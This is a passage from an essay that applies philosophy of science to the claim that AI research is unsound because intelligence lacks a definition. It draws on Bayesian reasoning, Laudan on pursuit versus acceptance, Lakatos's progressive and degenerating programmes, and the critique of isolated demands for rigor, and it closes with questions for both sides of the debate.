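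"Unsound" needs care too, because it covers every way of failing. Programmes fail because their goals are impossible or confused, or because the money runs out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that we can almost never work out how likely the evidence would be if every theory we had thought of were false, and "unsound" is nearly as vague. The critic will get a better estimate by naming a particular failure, such as researchers studying several unrelated abilities under one name. That failure would make a missing definition much more likely than a shortage of money would.

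### Counting the same fact twice

The 46 per cent applies only to a young programme and the 31 per cent only to an old one. A programme that still has no definition after decades also had none when it was young, so multiplying both ratios would count the same fact twice and give 27 per cent.

We may multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent: once we know whether the programme is sound, learning one piece doesn't change how likely the others are. Critics can easily break this rule. They may say that intelligence has no definition, that experts disagree about whether GPT-4 had it, and that rival measures rank machines differently, but these are largely the same complaint. Giving each one a likelihood ratio of 0.44 and multiplying them would put the probability that the programme is sound at 8 per cent.

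Defenders can overcount the evidence from benchmarks. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so three better scores are not three independent successes. Multiplying the odds by four for each one would raise the old programme's probability from 31 to 97 per cent.

The starting estimate may also already reflect the evidence. Somebody who began at 20 per cent because the field had no definition can't lower the figure again for the same reason. The factor of four for success should come from programmes that lack a definition, since their researchers have more freedom to pick favourable tests.

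### Working on an idea without believing it

We can't decide what to do from a probability alone. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from *pursuing* it, which means working on it to see what it can do. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) explains why scientists need both attitudes. A new theory nearly always has less evidence behind it than its established rivals. If scientists worked only on theories they had good reason to accept, no new theory would get the work it needs to become acceptable.

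When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, for example, he did not yet have a finished system to compare with the old Earth-centred one. On the account that Fischer follows, he judged that more tinkering was unlikely to make the old system both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting again. He could reasonably have thought this without proof that the Earth moved.

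Modern physicists make similar judgements. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023) quotes John Earman and Jesús Mosterín on cosmic inflation, the idea that the universe expanded enormously in its first instant. They called it "most interesting and worth pursuing" but then questioned the evidence for it.

The standards for pursuing a theory differ in kind from those for accepting it. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out that if pursuit simply required less support than acceptance, scientists would always work on whichever theory already had the most support. Laudan thought it could be reasonable to work on a theory with serious conceptual problems if it might solve problems that nobody had solved. A missing definition is a conceptual problem, so by his standard it doesn't rule out working on AI.

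Duerr and Fischer (2025) add in *Rationally warranted promise* that some kinds of reasoning, including analogy, are reasonable grounds for pursuing an idea but poor grounds for accepting it. The comparison with quantum gravity is therefore a better reason to let AI researchers continue than to believe them when they say they are close to succeeding.

Duerr and Fischer propose weighing what a project might teach us, and how likely it is to do so, against its cost. Suppose a project costs 2 units and has a 10 per cent chance of a result worth 50. Its expected gain is 5, so it is worth doing even though it will probably fail. Now suppose another project with the same cost has an 80 per cent chance of a result worth 10. Its expected gain is 8, so it should come first if there is money for only one. A critic who says "this is a waste of money" should therefore specify whether the research isn't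 worth its cost or the money would be better spent on something else. Scientists can rarely put numbers on any of this, and Duerr and Fischer expect them to rely on informed judgement instead.

Some projects are informative however they turn out. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or showed that the particle didn't exist. Training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another has the same advantage, since success or failure on the second task would be useful to know about even for someone who thinks general intelligence is a myth.

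Under Laudan's test for comparing programmes, as von Eckardt (1990) describes it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its theories have been getting better at solving problems faster than those of any rival. Von Eckardt criticised this test with particular attention to the dispute over cognitive science, another field that studies the mind. The test has a weakness in AI, because the rate of improvement depends on which problems we count. Language models have an excellent record on written questions but a much more limited record on housework. The test is still usable if both sides agree on a list of problems before comparing results.

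Someone whose confidence in AGI was only 31 per cent could sensibly fund research on it, but not announce that it was two years away. They might also oppose the research because they thought AGI would be dangerous, but that objection would be just as strong if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence.

### Progress and excuses

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a way to tell good research programmes from bad ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he thought each programme had a *hard core* of claims that its researchers refused to give up and a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they could change when a prediction failed. If a planet strayed from the path Newton's laws implied, astronomers looked for another planet pulling on it before they questioned the laws.

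Lakatos didn't think this was cheating. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars should seem to shift as the Earth went round the Sun. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published, and astronomers were right not to wait for that evidence.

Lakatos judged changes to a research programme by what they led to. A programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts something unexpected and at least some of these predictions come true. In the extract published as *Science as Successful Prediction*, he requires a new theory to lead to "the discovery of novel facts". For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it did. A programme is *degenerating* if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution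 would happen in the most industrialised society. It happened in Russia instead, and Marxists worked out an explanation afterwards.

This test doesn't require a definition of intelligence. To apply it to AI, we could ask researchers to write down, before they build their next system, something surprising that it will do because of how they built it. An example would be that training a model only on mathematics will make it better at planning journeys, if rival researchers expect it to make no difference. Predicting higher scores on the usual benchmarks wouldn't count, because the sceptics expect those too, and Lakatos gave no credit for predicting what everyone already believed.

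Lakatos's approach doesn't fit AI research perfectly, since he was judging theories and AI researchers mostly build machines. A machine can improve through more money and data without confirming any theory of intelligence. That improvement may be enough for an engineer, but it gives less support to claims about how far it will go.

A programme can also recover after doing badly on this test. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, applied it to two explanations of why groups differ in average IQ. He judged that the programme based on environment was degenerating and that the one based on heredity was doing better. In 1987 James Flynn reported very large differences in scores between generations of the same populations. The higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, so heredity couldn't explain the gap, and the environmental programme took the lead.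 Lakatos had always said that such recoveries were possible. His test is therefore a good way to assess a programme's current state but a poor way to predict its future.

### Mistakes on both sides

Defenders most often accuse critics of making an "isolated demand for rigor," a term from Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who said that nobody can step in the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells each rancher that nothing stays the same, so the cow isn't the one the rancher bought. But when he puts his money in the bank, he expects the same money back. Strict standards for identity are fine, but he applies them to the ranchers' cows and not to his own money.

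In Alexander's more realistic example, an official judges research on the minimum wage. He rejects a favourable study because its statistics are too weak, then a stronger one because it only shows a correlation, then a huge experiment because there might be unpublished failures. Each complaint is reasonable, but he then declares the question settled when a survey of six restaurants in Ohio points slightly the other way.

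Alexander suggests trying an argument on a control group, another case it should fit equally well. Some people won't discuss IQ without statistical proof that it measures one thing, but will happily discuss the crime rate, which counts arson and theft together. Alexander doesn't object to a statistician who is that strict about everything. Likewise, someone who says that AI research is hopeless without a definition of intelligence should check whether the same argument would make medicine hopeless, since health has no sharp definition either. If they accept that it would, they are at least consistent.

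Accusing critics of a double standard isn't always fair. A stricter standard is justified when more depends on the word, as when a contract's terms change once AGI arrives. Pointing out that other fields also lack sharp definitions doesn't solve the problem for AI research. Some defenders of that research also apply a double standard when they demand a strict definition of "real understanding" from anyone who says machines lack it, while doing without one for "intelligence".

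Both sides also choose comparisons that support their own view. Defenders cite temperature as readily as critics cite phlogiston. It helps to ask whether one would still cite the case if it had ended differently.

When a critic says that general intelligence doesn't exist, another mistake is to reply that science often begins in ignorance. This doesn't answer the critic, because we would also be unable to say what general intelligence is if it didn't exist. Defenders need evidence that the abilities grouped under that term are connected.

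The last mistake is to save a failed claim by redefining a vague word in it. Lakatos's work on mathematics contains a clear example. For a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is supposed to be 2. For a cube it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so the answer is 4. Mathematicians could reply that the rule applies only to solids without hollows or tunnels, which narrows the claim and leaves something to prove. Or they could say that a solid doesn't count unless the answer is 2, but then nothing could refute the rule, because it would be true by definition.

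People can protect a claim about intelligence from being proved wrong by changing what "intelligence" means. A forecast of AGI by a certain year is empty if the forecaster will call whatever exists that year AGI. The claim that no machine will ever be intelligent is also empty if "intelligent" means whatever machines can't yet do. Changing a definition after a claim fails is fine if the claim could still turn out false under the new definition.

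### Questions to ask

Anyone who makes the objection, or the reply to it, should be able to answer these questions.

1. Are you saying that the word means nothing, that nobody can aim at the thing, that nobody could recognise it, or that it doesn't exist?
2. What would make this research sound, and did you decide that before looking at the results?
3. How much commoner is a missing definition in unsound research than in sound research of the same age?
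4. Have you already counted this evidence under another name?
5. Do you want people to believe something or to work on something, and what else could they do with the money?
6. What surprising result do you expect that your opponents don't, and what will you give up if it fails to appear?
7. Have you tried your argument on a field that you have no quarrel with?
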